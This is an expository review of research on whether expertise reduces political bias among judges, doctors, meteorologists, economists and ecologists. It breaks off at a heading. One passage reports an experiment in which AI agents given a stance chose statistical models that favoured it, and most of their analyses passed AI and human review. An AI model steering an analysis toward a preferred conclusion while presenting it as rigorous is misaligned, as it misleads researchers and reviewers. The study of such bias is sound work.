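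Experiments on how people use cues have had more mixed results. If cues are a shortcut, people who think harder should rely on them less. Tappin and Mckay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, found that telling people more about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but getting them to think harder did not. Bakker, Lelkes and Malka, in *Understanding Partisan Cue Receptivity*, conclude that people who follow cues are more often using their mental resources to express an identity than compensating for limited resources. They found mixed evidence that cues work best on people with both a strong party identity and high ability, but if they are right, identity could be why people accept the cues.

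Cues from politicians also can't explain polarization on every issue. Tesler found that following the news had no influence on conservatives' rejection of evolution, and that growing agreement in Congress would probably not change it. Yet disagreement over evolution grows with education. Churches may give cues on evolution as parties do on climate change, or education may help religious people defend a belief they already hold.

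## Judges, doctors, meteorologists and nuclear scientists

Years of professional practice on one kind of problem might make people's judgement of it depend less on their politics. The best evidence for this comes from an experiment in which American judges agreed about legal cases that divided the public along cultural lines. But doctors and meteorologists still differ by politics on some questions within their own fields, and scientists from different disciplines disagree about nuclear waste.

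### Two cases with a political detail

For *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues gave the same two legal problems to 253 judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. All the judges served in state courts, about half in trial courts and half in appeals courts. Participants decided each case as if they were the judge, and later answered four questions that placed them on the two cultural worldview scales.

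In the case called Littering, the law forbids leaving "junk" or "other debris" in a wildlife preserve. The defendants left 400 reusable water containers in the desert near the Mexican border for people to drink from. Half the participants read that the defendants were aid workers helping migrants who were crossing illegally. The other half read that they were construction workers building a border fence to keep migrants out. The law is the same for aid workers and construction workers, so this difference shouldn't affect the verdict.

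In Disclosure, a police officer tells his sister, who runs a family planning centre, that a job applicant belongs to a group on the other side of the abortion debate. In one version the centre gives out information about abortion, and in the other it counsels women on alternatives to it. It is a crime for an official to "knowingly" violate a ban on releasing confidential information. The officer knew the information was confidential but says he had never heard of the law. Participants had to decide whether that is a defence.

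Members of the public were harsher on the defendants they were likely to dislike. Among hierarchical individualists, 77 percent found that the aid workers had broken the law, but only 41 percent found that the construction workers had. Among egalitarian communitarians, the figures were 52 percent for the aid workers and 74 percent for the construction workers. The effect was weaker in Disclosure.

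Most judges and lawyers, by contrast, decided in both versions that the containers were not debris and that the officer had committed a crime. The next table shows how much more likely people were to find a violation when that verdict suited their worldview, in percentage points with 95 percent margins of error.

| | Littering | Disclosure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 29 (±9) | 16 (±9) | 22 (±6) |
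| Law students | 8 (±20) | 15 (±18) | 12 (±14) |
| Lawyers | −1 (±22) | 5 (±19) | 2 (±14) |
| Judges | −6 (±20) | −5 (±14) | −5 (±12) |

Judges were clearly less biased than the public, with a difference of 27 points (±14). But the margins of error allow for a bias of up to 7 points among judges and 16 among lawyers. Kahan and colleagues calculated that the judges' results were 20 times as likely with no bias as with a bias of 10 points, but only 2.7 times as likely as with a bias of 5 points. The lawyers' results were about twice as likely with no bias as with a bias of 10 points, and no more likely with no bias than with a bias of 5 points. The students' estimate is too imprecise to distinguish them from either the public or a group with no bias.

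### Judgement that works in one domain

Kahan's earlier work gave reason to expect the opposite result. If people use reasoning skill to defend their group's position, judges should be especially good at finding legal arguments for the verdict they want. In an earlier study, a large sample of state judges averaged 1.23 correct answers on a short test of reasoning problems like the bat and ball, compared with about 0.65 for the general public.

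To explain why judges did better, Kahan and colleagues distinguish general reasoning skill from professional judgement. They draw on Howard Margolis, who argued that experts learn to recognise patterns. An experienced chess player recognises a strong position without calculating more moves than a weaker player does, and a doctor thinks of likely diseases before ordering tests. The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn had called a similar ability in lawyers "situation sense". A lawyer who reads Disclosure recognises an old problem about ignorance of the law, and so pays little attention to what kind of centre the sister runs.

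Because this ability comes from practice on a particular kind of problem, it should not help with other kinds. Kahan and colleagues tested this by asking the same people to rate eight risks to society, four of which were environmental (global warming, nuclear power, air pollution and water pollution). We used their published regression to estimate the gap in combined environmental ratings between hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians one standard deviation from the average on both worldview scales. The gap was about 1.4 standard deviations among the public, 1.1 among judges and law students, and 0.7 among lawyers.

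Judges with different worldviews disagreed widely about environmental risks, but their worldviews made no detectable difference to their verdicts. Kahan and colleagues call this domain-specific immunity to identity-protective cognition. They say that judges and lawyers were as divided over societal risks as the public. That is roughly true of the judges but not of the lawyers, whose gap on environmental risks was about half as wide as the public's. On the other four risks, which included marijuana legalization and teenage pregnancy, both professions were slightly more divided than the public.

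### Limits of the judges experiment

The judges may have agreed because they knew the usual answer. Between 82 and 95 percent of lawyers in the opposing cultural groups convicted the officer in Disclosure, which leaves little room for politics to make a difference. Kahan and colleagues would reply that professional judgement consists of recognising the usual answer. They also chose ambiguous laws, and they cite two Supreme Court decisions that differ on whether a person must know that their conduct is illegal. Still, agreement on these two problems doesn't show how judges would handle a case for which their training suggests no usual answer.

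The political detail was also irrelevant to the law, while many real cases require value judgements. In an earlier experiment, Redding and Reppucci (1999) asked judges and law students about research on whether the death penalty deters crime. The judges' politics did not affect whether they would admit the research as evidence, but did affect how much weight they gave it in deciding whether the death penalty was constitutional. Kahan and colleagues argue that this difference isn't evidence of bias, because constitutional law legitimately calls for value judgements. The distinction is reasonable, but it means impartial judges could still divide along political lines in some of the most controversial cases.

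The judges were volunteers deciding imaginary cases with nothing at stake, and they knew the study was about legal reasoning. The experiment also does not show that training caused the difference, since people who become judges may have been unusual before they studied law. The students' intermediate result fits gradual learning but is too imprecise to establish it.

Kahan and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the result is some reason to discount the claim that climate scientists' politics distort their findings. They add that "discount does not mean dismiss" and that studies of the scientists themselves would be better evidence.

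### Doctors and politicized treatments

The evidence on doctors is less reassuring. The political scientist Eitan Hersh and the psychiatrist Matthew Goldenberg used voter records from 29 American states to identify more than 20,000 primary care doctors registered as Democrats or Republicans. They invited 1,529 of them, and 306 took part, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The doctors read nine short descriptions of patients and rated the seriousness of each patient's problem on a ten-point scale. Five of the descriptions concerned relatively apolitical problems, such as smoking, depression and obesity. The other four concerned marijuana, guns in a home with small children, several past abortions, and visits to sex workers.

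Large party differences appeared only on marijuana, guns and abortion. Democratic doctors worried more about guns, and Republican doctors worried more about marijuana use and abortions. Infectious Disease News (2016) reports that doctors from the two parties would also have offered different treatment. Hersh and Goldenberg included many Democrats and Republicans who worked in the same practices, to reduce the chance that the two groups differed only because they were used to different patients.

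But a rating of seriousness combines facts with values. Two doctors could agree on the chance that a child will find a gun and still disagree about whether gun storage is a doctor's business. The study was also small and asked about imaginary patients. The Associated Press (2016), in *Survey: Doctors' political views may affect patient care*, notes that the study left out doctors in states without party registration and couldn't show whether doctors had recently changed party.

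Whether a drug works against COVID-19 is more clearly a factual question. *The political polarization of COVID-19 treatments among physicians and laypeople in the United States* (Levin, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) compared doctors who treat critically ill patients with members of the public. The surveys covered 592 doctors and 900 laypeople between April 2020 and April 2022, according to Harvard Kennedy School. In both groups, conservatives had a higher opinion of the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine, which some politicians had promoted as a treatment, and a lower opinion of vaccination. Conservative doctors were about five times as likely as liberal and moderate doctors to say they would give hydroxychloroquine to a hypothetical patient, according to *Your political views might influence your attitudes towards COVID treatments*.

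Doctors were less polarized than laypeople on average. CIDRAP's *Political leaning influences doctors' beliefs about COVID treatments, study finds* explains that this was largely because liberal and moderate doctors agreed with each other, while conservative doctors often differed from them about as much as conservative laypeople differed from other laypeople. The antiparasitic drug ivermectin was an exception. UPMC (2023), the hospital system linked to the University of Pittsburgh, reports that more conservative laypeople viewed ivermectin more favourably, but found no such pattern among doctors.

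Levin and colleagues also ran experiments in which participants judged scientific evidence about a drug, and only some knew it was ivermectin. Politics influenced people's judgments of the evidence more when they knew the name. As in the judges experiment, the researchers changed a label and left the evidence alone. But a defendant's views on immigration are irrelevant to a littering law, while a doctor who knows a drug's name may recall other research on it. Earlier beliefs could therefore explain some of the difference.

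Polarization among doctors was associated with a preference for partisan cable news, but not with exposure to scientific research. This suggests that doctors, like other people, learn from political media which treatments each side favors.

Doctors' decisions about hypothetical patients may not reflect how they treat real ones. In *Political polarization in medicine*, Kim linked doctors' campaign donations to claims from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older Americans. Republican and Democratic doctors spent the same amount per patient in 1999, but by 2019 Republican doctors spent 13 percent more, or about $70 a year. The change began in the mid-2000s, when the parties were fighting over health policy. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Partisan Polarization Has Crept Into the Doctor's Office* quotes Kim as saying the difference probably lies in doctors' "beliefs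 and values".

A fixed difference between Republican and Democratic doctors does not easily explain the timing. Doctors may have changed how they practise as medicine became more political, or doctors with different styles of practice may have moved towards different parties. Doctors who donate are probably more partisan than other doctors, so the gap across the profession could be smaller.

Studies conflict on whether doctors' politics affect end-of-life care. Kim found that Republican doctors were more likely to give cancer patients chemotherapy in their last two weeks of life. *The politicization of physicians*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, describes this as a common sign of overly aggressive treatment. But according to Harvard Medical School, a 2018 study by Anupam Jena and colleagues compared the actual treatment decisions of doctors with different political affiliations and found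 no evidence that party affected end-of-life care.

### Meteorologists and climate scientists

Meteorologists work in a field close to climate change, the subject that divides the public most. *Meteorologists' Views About Global Warming* (Stenhouse, Maibach and colleagues, 2014) reports an email survey of 7,062 professional members of the American Meteorological Society, of whom 1,854 (26 percent) replied. The table shows how many respondents thought humans had caused most of the warming of the past 150 years, and how many thought humans had contributed at all.

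| Field and publications in the past five years | People | Mostly human | Humans contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate science, mostly on climate | 124 | 78% | 93% |
| Climate science, mostly on other topics | 82 | 71% | 93% |
| Climate science, none | 26 | 38% | 65% |
| Meteorology, mostly on climate | 61 | 61% | 79% |
| Meteorology, mostly on other topics | 501 | 57% | 78% |
| Meteorology, none | 641 | 35% | 59% |

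In both fields, people who published research were much more likely to accept human-caused warming than people who didn't. The figures probably understate agreement among experts, because the survey asked about the past 150 years and the evidence of human influence is much stronger for the past 50. Six members wrote to say that they would have answered differently about the past 50 years.

When Stenhouse and colleagues analysed the influences together, the best predictor of a member's views was how many climate scientists the member thought accepted human-caused warming. Political ideology came next, with liberals more convinced than conservatives, and both were stronger predictors than expertise. This comparison may understate the effect of expertise. If training persuades people by teaching them that most climate scientists agree, the analysis attributes that effect to perceived consensus.

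Stenhouse and colleagues contrast their result with the 2012 climate survey, in which Americans with higher science literacy were very slightly less worried about climate change. They suggest that knowing elementary facts differs from having graduate training and publishing climate research. The contrast is plausible, but it concerns the average effect of knowledge. They don't report whether ideology and expertise interacted, so their results can't show whether the political gap was narrower among the most expert members.

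High overall agreement can coexist with a wide political gap. In the most expert group, 22 percent did not say that warming was mostly human-caused. If a fifth of the group were conservatives, all of them could have been in that 22 percent, which would make the gap almost as wide as possible. Nothing suggests that this happened, but it would be consistent with the overall percentages.

Two earlier surveys that Stenhouse and colleagues cite offer indirect evidence that topic expertise narrows the gap. Among members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, who come from many fields, about 94 percent of liberals but only 44 percent of conservatives thought warming was mostly due to human activity. Rosenberg and colleagues' survey of American climate scientists, published in 2010, found that politics was related to the scientists' opinions on climate policy but not to their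 views on the basic science. The two surveys asked different questions, so they can't establish how much difference expertise makes, but the first does show that a scientific career is not enough to remove the divide.

### Nuclear waste and the scientist's field

Experts can also disagree because they trained in different subjects. For *Politics and Scientific Expertise*, Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993) surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers about environmental risks, especially those from nuclear waste. Life scientists saw greater danger in nuclear energy and waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did.

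Engineers and biologists may disagree because engineers know more about how to contain waste, while biologists know more about what radiation does to living things if it escapes. But life scientists also rated environmental risks in general as higher, which specialised knowledge of radiation wouldn't explain. People who worry about the environment may be more likely to study biology, or studying biology may make people worry more. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

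Advice on nuclear safety also depends on both the size of the hazard and a judgment about how much caution is worth its drawbacks. Silva and Jenkins-Smith's *From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards* examines how experts' beliefs about radiation relate to the safety standards they prefer in polarized technical communities.

### When training might bring agreement

None of these studies varied the conditions under which experts work, so explanations for why some professionals agree more than others are tentative. Having an agreed question seems to help. In the littering case, the question was whether a particular law covered a particular act, while the doctors had to decide how serious a problem was with no common standard. The death penalty experiment is more informative because it involved the same judges throughout. Their politics mattered when they interpreted the constitution but not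 when they decided whether to admit evidence. *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* argues that how risk is defined can determine which option looks safest, so experts who define risk differently may disagree even with the same data.

Feedback should also matter if professional judgement depends on pattern recognition, because people need to see their mistakes to learn which patterns are reliable. The feedback has to concern the question at issue. Weather forecasters find out every day whether yesterday's forecast was right, but they learn little from this about what caused a century of warming. That may be why so many meteorologists who don't publish research doubt the human role. Feedback on nuclear waste could take centuries, and a doctor who gives a patient a drug never sees what would have happened without it.

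Shared methods can help people with different values interpret evidence in the same way. Climate researchers use much of the same data, and to publish they have to satisfy expert reviewers, who may not share their politics. Biologists and nuclear engineers share fewer methods with each other. Economists share many methods but often lack clear feedback, which makes them a useful comparison.

A high score on a general science quiz provides none of these things. High scorers still have to decide whom to trust about the climate, and politics can influence that choice, whereas a climate scientist can check much of the evidence directly. This difference would explain why topic expertise can bring agreement when general science literacy doesn't, without assuming that scientifically literate people use their knowledge to defend their group.

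Experts who share methods and face a clear question can still divide along political lines. Critical care doctors had similar training and faced a factual question about their own patients, but conservatives still judged hydroxychloroquine more favourably than liberals did. *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* suggests that worldviews influence scientists most at the limits of their expertise, and COVID-19, as a new disease, put many doctors in that position.

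## Political views and research among economists

Economists learn much the same theory and statistics wherever they train, and many study taxes, wages and trade, which political parties dispute. Surveys of economists can therefore show whether people with shared methods still divide along political lines. Economists agree more than their public disagreements suggest, but when they disagree, their positions tend to match their politics.

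A political gap among economists could have several causes. Two economists may agree about what a policy would do but want different things from it. Left-leaning economists may study poverty while right-leaning ones study regulation, so the two groups know different evidence. Or an economist's politics may bias how she reads the evidence.

### A panel of leading economists

The business school Chicago Booth asks a panel of prominent economists whether they agree with, disagree with or are uncertain about statements on policy. *Views among Economists* (Gordon and Dahl, 2013) found broad consensus on the panel, especially on questions with a large research literature. *Consensus in economics and biology* (Collins, 2013) reports that the panel had 41 members and that, on average, about 6 percent disagreed with the consensus answer to a question and about 25 percent were uncertain.

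Gordon and Dahl also looked for groups of panel members who agreed with each other but not with the rest of the panel, and found none, liberal or conservative. Younger economists departed from the consensus somewhat more often, but not on the same questions as each other. These findings fit economists' view of their own profession, that they disagree when evidence is thin and come to agree as it accumulates.

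The 6 percent figure is so low partly because it leaves out everyone who was uncertain. If every Democrat on a panel agreed that a spending programme created jobs and every Republican was uncertain, the panel would be split by party even though nobody disagreed with the consensus answer.

Collins notes that economists might also disagree more if the panel were asked whether the benefits of a stimulus outweighed its costs, and not just whether it affected jobs. Bet On It's *An Amazing Consensus among Economists* objects to treating agreement among 41 selected people as agreement among economists in general. It cites a survey in which only 49.3 percent of economics professors opposed raising the minimum wage, and in which Democratic and Republican voters often gave quite different answers.

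Van Gunten, Martin and Teplitskiy (2016), in *Consensus, Polarization, and Alignment in the Economics Profession*, reanalysed the panel's answers and did find a political pattern. They looked for alignment, meaning that a person's answer to one question helps predict their answers to others. Alignment can exist alongside consensus. Suppose 20 percent of economists reject the majority view on the minimum wage, and 20 percent reject it on trade. Then 4 percent will reject both if the two are unrelated, and 20 percent will if the same people dissent each time. Either way, 80 percent agree with the majority on each question.

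Van Gunten and colleagues found that panel members' answers lined up along a left-right dimension related to their party. The panel had only 41 members, but in representative surveys of American economists, Van Gunten (2023), in *Mapping economists' belief spaces using survey data*, also found that agreement was fairly high and that the remaining disagreements followed ideological lines.

The divide looks sharper among economists who take part in politics. *Devided we stand* (2023) studies economists who sign policy petitions and argues that they split much as American politics does. But economists only sign petitions they agree with, and those without strong views may never sign one, so petitions probably make the profession look more divided than it is.

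### Values and estimates

Many survey questions ask what the government should do, which depends partly on values. Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998), in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*, tried to separate economists' values from their beliefs about facts. They surveyed specialists in labour economics and public economics at 40 leading American research universities. The specialists gave their opinions of policy proposals and estimated the relevant economic quantities, each with a range they were 95 percent sure contained the true value. They then answered questions about their values, such as how they weighed efficiency against equality.

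The economists' policy positions were more closely related to their values than to their estimates, so better estimates alone might not settle their disagreements about policy.

The comparison may exaggerate the role of values, though. An estimate covers only one of a policy's many effects, while a question about redistribution is close to asking about the policy itself. Answers about values can also depend on beliefs about facts, because someone who thinks redistribution badly damages the economy has a reason to put efficiency first.

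The specialists also disagreed about the facts. Fuchs and colleagues found that the specialists' estimates varied too much to justify the narrow 95 percent ranges they gave. If the ranges were as reliable as stated, most of them would overlap around the true value. But economists whose estimates were far from the median tended to give wider ranges, so they seem to have had some sense that they might be wrong.

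### Political language in research papers

Politics could affect economists' published work as well as their answers to surveys. Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2022), in *Political Language in Economics*, which the Economic Journal published in 2024, looked for signs of this in the wording of academic articles. They started with economists whose political behaviour they could observe through campaign donations and petitions, and used machine learning to find phrases that were more common in one side's articles. They checked that they could use these phrases to predict the politics of economists left out of the first step, and then estimated the politics of everyone else in the same way.

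The estimates showed that economists with different politics tend to work in different fields. This sorting can affect what a field studies and who reviews its papers, though it doesn't make anyone's research wrong. If a field attracts mostly people on one political side, its members may agree partly because they share the same politics.

Economists' predicted politics were also correlated with their results when they estimated the same quantity. One such quantity is how much high earners' reported income falls when their taxes rise. Moving from the estimate by the most left-wing authors to the one by the most right-wing authors lowered the optimal top tax rate from 84 percent to 58 percent. The standard formula for the rate that raises the most revenue is

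top rate = 1 / (1 + a × e)

where e measures how strongly reported income responds to taxes and a depends on how incomes are spread at the top. A rate of 84 percent requires a × e to be about 0.19, and a rate of 58 percent requires about 0.72. For the same spread of incomes, the second estimate of e is therefore almost four times the first.

These are the two ends of the range, so typical economists on the left and right would differ by much less. Research could also influence economists' politics. An economist who keeps finding that high taxes raise little money might start to support Republicans and to write more like other conservatives. Separating bias from this kind of learning requires an experiment, or at least a measure of economists' politics from before they did the research.

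### The same statement under different names

For *Who Said or What Said?* (2019), Mohsen Javdani and Ha-Joon Chang asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries to rate their agreement with statements about economics. They randomly attributed each statement to a mainstream economist, to a less mainstream one with a different ideology, or to no one. Participants agreed less with the same statement when it was attributed to the less mainstream economist or to no one, although 82 percent said that only the content should matter.

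An author's name can be useful evidence, because a respected economist is more likely to be right than an unknown one, and knowing who wrote a short statement can clarify its meaning. Javdani and Chang reply that the names didn't change how confident participants were in their ratings, and that the effect of changing the name differed considerably with participants' own politics. But agreement also fell when they removed the name altogether. Hostility towards a rival school can't explain that drop, which looks more like deference to famous economists.

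Other fields have more direct evidence of political bias. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) describes an experiment in which psychologists reviewed a paper about student activists who had occupied a campus building. Left-leaning reviewers ranked the paper higher when it concluded that the activists had greater well-being than other students, though the paper was otherwise identical.

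### Seventy-three teams and one hypothesis

Biased reviewing affects which studies get published, but researchers' politics might also affect the results they produce. The best-known evidence comes from *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty* (2022), in which Breznau, Rinke and colleagues gave 161 researchers in 73 teams the same international survey data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions, health care and housing. Most participants were sociologists or political scientists and few were economists, so the study shows how social scientists use statistical methods that economists also use, but not how economists in particular use them.

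Every team first reproduced an earlier study that had found little or no effect, then designed its own tests and submitted a plan before running them. All the researchers who finished became co-authors whatever they found, so they did not need to look for a striking result.

The results still varied widely. The teams reported 1,253 estimates. A quarter were significantly negative, 17 percent were significantly positive and the rest were not clearly different from zero. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions in all. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23 and called it untestable with these data in 12.

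Breznau and colleagues recorded 107 common decisions the teams made, such as which countries to include, but these explained only 2.6 percent of the variation in the estimates. The researchers' expertise, attitudes to immigration and beliefs about the hypothesis explained at most another 1.2 percent.

Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, thinks these results are less alarming than they look. The teams could use two measures of immigration and six areas of social policy, so they were testing several hypotheses rather than one. Most estimates were close to zero, in line with the earlier study. Much of the variation was between estimates by the same team, and the earlier study's 174 estimates had been about as spread out. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to recreate a common situation in social science, in which researchers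 have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it, rather than to replicate a finding or identify the best test.

Model choice may matter less in published research. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* describes checks on 110 articles from leading journals. When other researchers reanalysed the data, 72 percent of the significant estimates stayed significant and in the same direction, and the median effect was almost unchanged. But these researchers already knew the original approach, while Breznau's teams had to design their own tests.

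### Views on immigration and the choice of model

Breznau and colleagues had concluded that researchers' views didn't explain their results. In their 2026 paper, Borjas and Breznau argue that the main analysis behind this conclusion was unsuitable because it compared teams that had made similar modelling decisions. For example, if a team's views lead it to leave out certain countries, and this changes its result, views will seem to make no difference among teams that left out the same countries.

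Before seeing the data, the researchers said whether immigration laws in their country should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau called a team pro-immigration if more than half its members strongly favoured relaxing the laws. They called a remaining team anti-immigration if at least one member strongly favoured tougher laws. In the table below, an estimate of 0.01 means that public support for social programmes rises by one percentage point when the immigrant share of the population rises by one percentage point. Breznau and colleagues had described the same numbers as standardized effects, so this conversion is rough.

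| | Anti-immigration teams | Moderate teams | Pro-immigration teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of teams | 9 | 31 | 31 |
| Average estimate | −0.019 | −0.008 | 0.014 |
| Large, significant negative estimates | 11.9% | 8.6% | 2.8% |
| Large, significant positive estimates | 3.7% | 5.0% | 5.9% |
| Quality rating (standard deviations from average) | 0.03 | 0.35 | −0.33 |

The averages differ in the direction expected if the teams were biased. After adjusting for the teams' disciplines, skills, experience and size, Borjas and Breznau estimated the gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams at 0.085, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 0.061.

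They traced much of this gap to five decisions:

- whether to combine the questions about different social programmes into one score
- whether to measure immigration by the number of immigrants living in a country or by net arrivals
- whether to use a method that allows for differences between countries and years
- whether to include every available country
- whether to include the 2016 survey.

The teams used 58 combinations of these decisions, and Borjas and Breznau calculated the average estimate for each. Pro-immigration teams chose combinations that averaged 0.058 higher than the ones anti-immigration teams chose. This is 68 percent of the 0.085 gap. With another measure of the teams' views, the share was 54 percent.

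These shares are probably too high. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest averages, so those averages are just these teams' results and include the effects of everything else the teams did.

The quality ratings came from other participants, who read descriptions of the models without seeing the results. They gave lower ratings to teams with strong views on either side. Borjas and Breznau suggest that the raters may have preferred conventional models, which aren't necessarily more accurate.

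If the gap is real, prior beliefs about the hypothesis don't seem to explain it. Researchers' views on immigration law had almost no correlation (−0.08) with whether they expected immigration to reduce support for social policies, and adjusting for this expectation barely changed the gap. That would suggest the teams were drawn to the answers they preferred rather than the ones they expected. But it isn't obvious which answer a supporter of immigration should prefer. A reader commenting on Stats and Society's *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* points out that some libertarians favour immigration because they hope it will reduce support for the welfare state.

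### The dispute over the reanalysis

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the numbers but concluded that the gap was a statistical artifact. Their main objection was to how Borjas and Breznau adjusted for discipline, which was to sort the teams into categories by discipline and effectively compare teams only within each category. Four teams were each alone in their category, so their 80 estimates had no influence on the result. Those estimates went against the hypothesis of ideological bias. When Auspurg and Brüderl recoded the disciplines to include these estimates, the gap was no longer statistically significant. It also lost significance when they used the outcome measure and weights from the 2022 study.

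They also ask why the gap depends on adjusting for discipline. Borjas and Breznau report in their supplement that the gap in average estimates was about 0.05 and not statistically significant without any adjustments, and about 0.10 after adjusting for discipline alone. They justify the adjustment by noting that disciplines teach different methods and may attract people with different politics. That is a sensible reason to adjust, but it doesn't explain why the gap doubled.

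In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau deny that there was a coding error and say that their critics present no new evidence that would require them to correct their conclusions. They also point out that the original paper acknowledged its small sample and other limitations.

Borjas and Breznau ran 883 versions of the analysis and found an effect in 88 percent of them, counting results that would arise by chance less than one time in ten. Stats and Society reports that Auspurg and Brüderl found a significant effect in only 3 of their 84 versions, all of which kept Borjas and Breznau's main modelling choices. The evidence that researchers' views affect their choice of model therefore seems to depend on how the data are analysed.

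A result this sensitive, based on only nine anti-immigration teams, is weak evidence. An unadjusted comparison holds up somewhat better. Pro-immigration teams were about 12 percentage points less likely than all other teams to report a large, significant negative effect, with a margin of error of about 8 points. The comparison still relies on Borjas and Breznau's weights and outcome measure, but not on how they coded the disciplines.

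### Watching the search for a model

Borjas and Breznau couldn't see which models the teams had tried and discarded. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, avoided this problem by giving the immigration question to AI agents, which are language models that can write and run their own analyses. They gave each agent a prompt that described either a pro- or an anti-immigration belief, and asked it for a rigorous analysis but not for any particular result. Each agent tried ten statistical models in each of ten rounds and then chose one of the 100 to report.

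The two groups of agents got nearly identical results in the first round, then moved apart as they used earlier results to decide what to try next. The gap widened again when they chose a model to report. When simple models showed a small negative effect, an anti-immigration agent treated it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare, while a pro-immigration agent treated it as possibly distorted by differences between countries and added more controls. The final gap was 0.020, or 72 percent of the 0.028 gap that Miao and colleagues calculated for the human teams with a stated position. A gap of 0.008 remained after Miao and colleagues scrambled the data so that immigration had no real relationship with attitudes to welfare.

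Reviewers would have had trouble spotting the bias. Another AI system that checked for major errors passed 86 percent of the agents' analyses across this and three other research questions. A majority of human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields passed 31 of a sample of 40.

The experiment shows that respectable models of the immigration data can support opposite conclusions, so a biased researcher could reach the conclusion they prefer without making an obvious mistake. It doesn't show that human researchers search in the same biased way as the agents, which may have been playing the part that their prompt described.

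### Whether expertise widens the gap

These studies show political differences among experts, but most of them included only experts, so they do not show that the differences grow with expertise. Fuchs and colleagues surveyed specialists at leading universities, and the Chicago panel consists of prominent economists.

Breznau and colleagues measured expertise and found that teams with more expertise agreed with each other no more than other teams did. Borjas and Breznau adjusted for statistical skill and experience with the topic, but didn't report whether the gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams was wider among the more skilled or experienced. Pro-immigration teams had more statistical skill on average, by about 0.6 standard deviations. With only nine teams on one side, that difference would make it harder to compare the gap across skill levels.

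Javdani and Chang come closest to a direct test. Changing or removing the name on a statement affected specialists in the relevant area about as much as it affected other economists. Identity-protective cognition predicts a larger effect among specialists, while the deficit account predicts a smaller one.

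## Economists and ecologists on the limits to growth

Since about 1970, economists and ecologists have disagreed over whether the world economy can keep growing on a finite planet. Many economists expect rising prices and new technology to overcome shortages, while many ecologists expect growth to destroy irreplaceable natural systems. Both sides are trained, and they divide more by field than by political party.

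### Two accounts of scarcity

Two books made the ecologists' case famous. Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, predicted mass famine in *The Population Bomb* (1968). In *The Limits to Growth* (1972), Donella Meadows and colleagues used a computer model to project population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources. In their standard run, industry used up the resources that were easiest to reach and had to spend more and more of its capital extracting the rest. Industrial output collapsed during the twenty-first century, and food production and population followed. When they doubled the stock of resources, industry grew larger, and pollution caused the collapse instead.

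These projections depend on societies responding slowly. Something that doubles every 20 years is still at half its limit 20 years before reaching it, so a society that takes decades to respond will overshoot.

Economists replied that prices give an earlier warning. When a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, which gives buyers a reason to use less of it, recycle it or switch to something else, and gives mining companies a reason to look for more. The Hoover Institution cites iron ore, of which world reserves were 19 billion tons in 1950. Over the next 50 years companies dug up 37.6 billion tons, yet in 2000 the reserves were 140 billion. This is possible because "reserves" include only ore that someone has found and could mine at a profit, so exploration and better machinery add to them. Cato Unbound's *Resources Are More Abundant Than Ever, and People Are the Reason* (2021) describes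 a cycle in which scarcity raises prices, high prices encourage innovation, and innovation brings abundance. The cycle requires property rights and free exchange.

The Yale economist William Nordhaus criticised an earlier model, on which Meadows and colleagues had built, for leaving out prices. In 1973 he showed that more optimistic assumptions about technology could prevent its collapse. His fellow economist Robert Solow turned the dispute into a question about substitution. Suppose that, with labour held fixed,

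output = K^0.3 × R^0.05

where K is the stock of buildings and machines and R is the quantity of natural resources that people use each year. Halving R lowers output by only 3.4 percent, and 12 percent more capital makes up the loss. Solow showed in 1974 that in an economy of this kind, with a constant population, consumption can stay level for ever on a finite stock of resources, provided that the exponent on capital is larger than the exponent on resources. Each year people use a little less of the resource and a little more capital. But he also accepted that if every unit of output needs some minimum amount of the resource, a finite stock can support only a finite amount of output, and the economy must eventually run down. He thought the evidence favoured substitution.

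Herman Daly, an economist at odds with most of his profession, thought such formulas failed to account for physics because they allow output to hold steady while resource use shrinks almost to nothing. This is like baking the same cake with hardly any flour by using a bigger oven. He thought capital and natural resources mostly work together and can't replace each other. For example, adding boats doesn't increase the catch once the fish have gone. Daly helped to found ecological economics, which treats the economy as part of the natural world and studies how large it can safely become.

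Ecologists also use the idea of carrying capacity, the number of individuals that an environment can support indefinitely. An article in MIT Technology Review argues that places such as Singapore and the Netherlands can be crowded only because the rest of the world is not. These places draw food and materials from land elsewhere, so their prosperity doesn't show that the whole planet could be as crowded. In 1994, when the human population was 5.5 billion, Ehrlich and his co-authors estimated that its best size was 1.5 to 2 billion.

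The price argument works well for metals, which people own and trade, but badly for a stable climate or the insects that pollinate crops. No price rises when a wetland stops cleaning the water that runs through it. Most mainstream economists accept this and recommend taxing pollution, which narrows the disagreement to how far manufactured goods can replace natural systems and whether damage will come gradually enough for people to react. Economists also point to a long series of failed predictions that resources would run out, while ecologists answer that a population living off a stock of resources does well until the stock is nearly gone.

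### The bet on five metals

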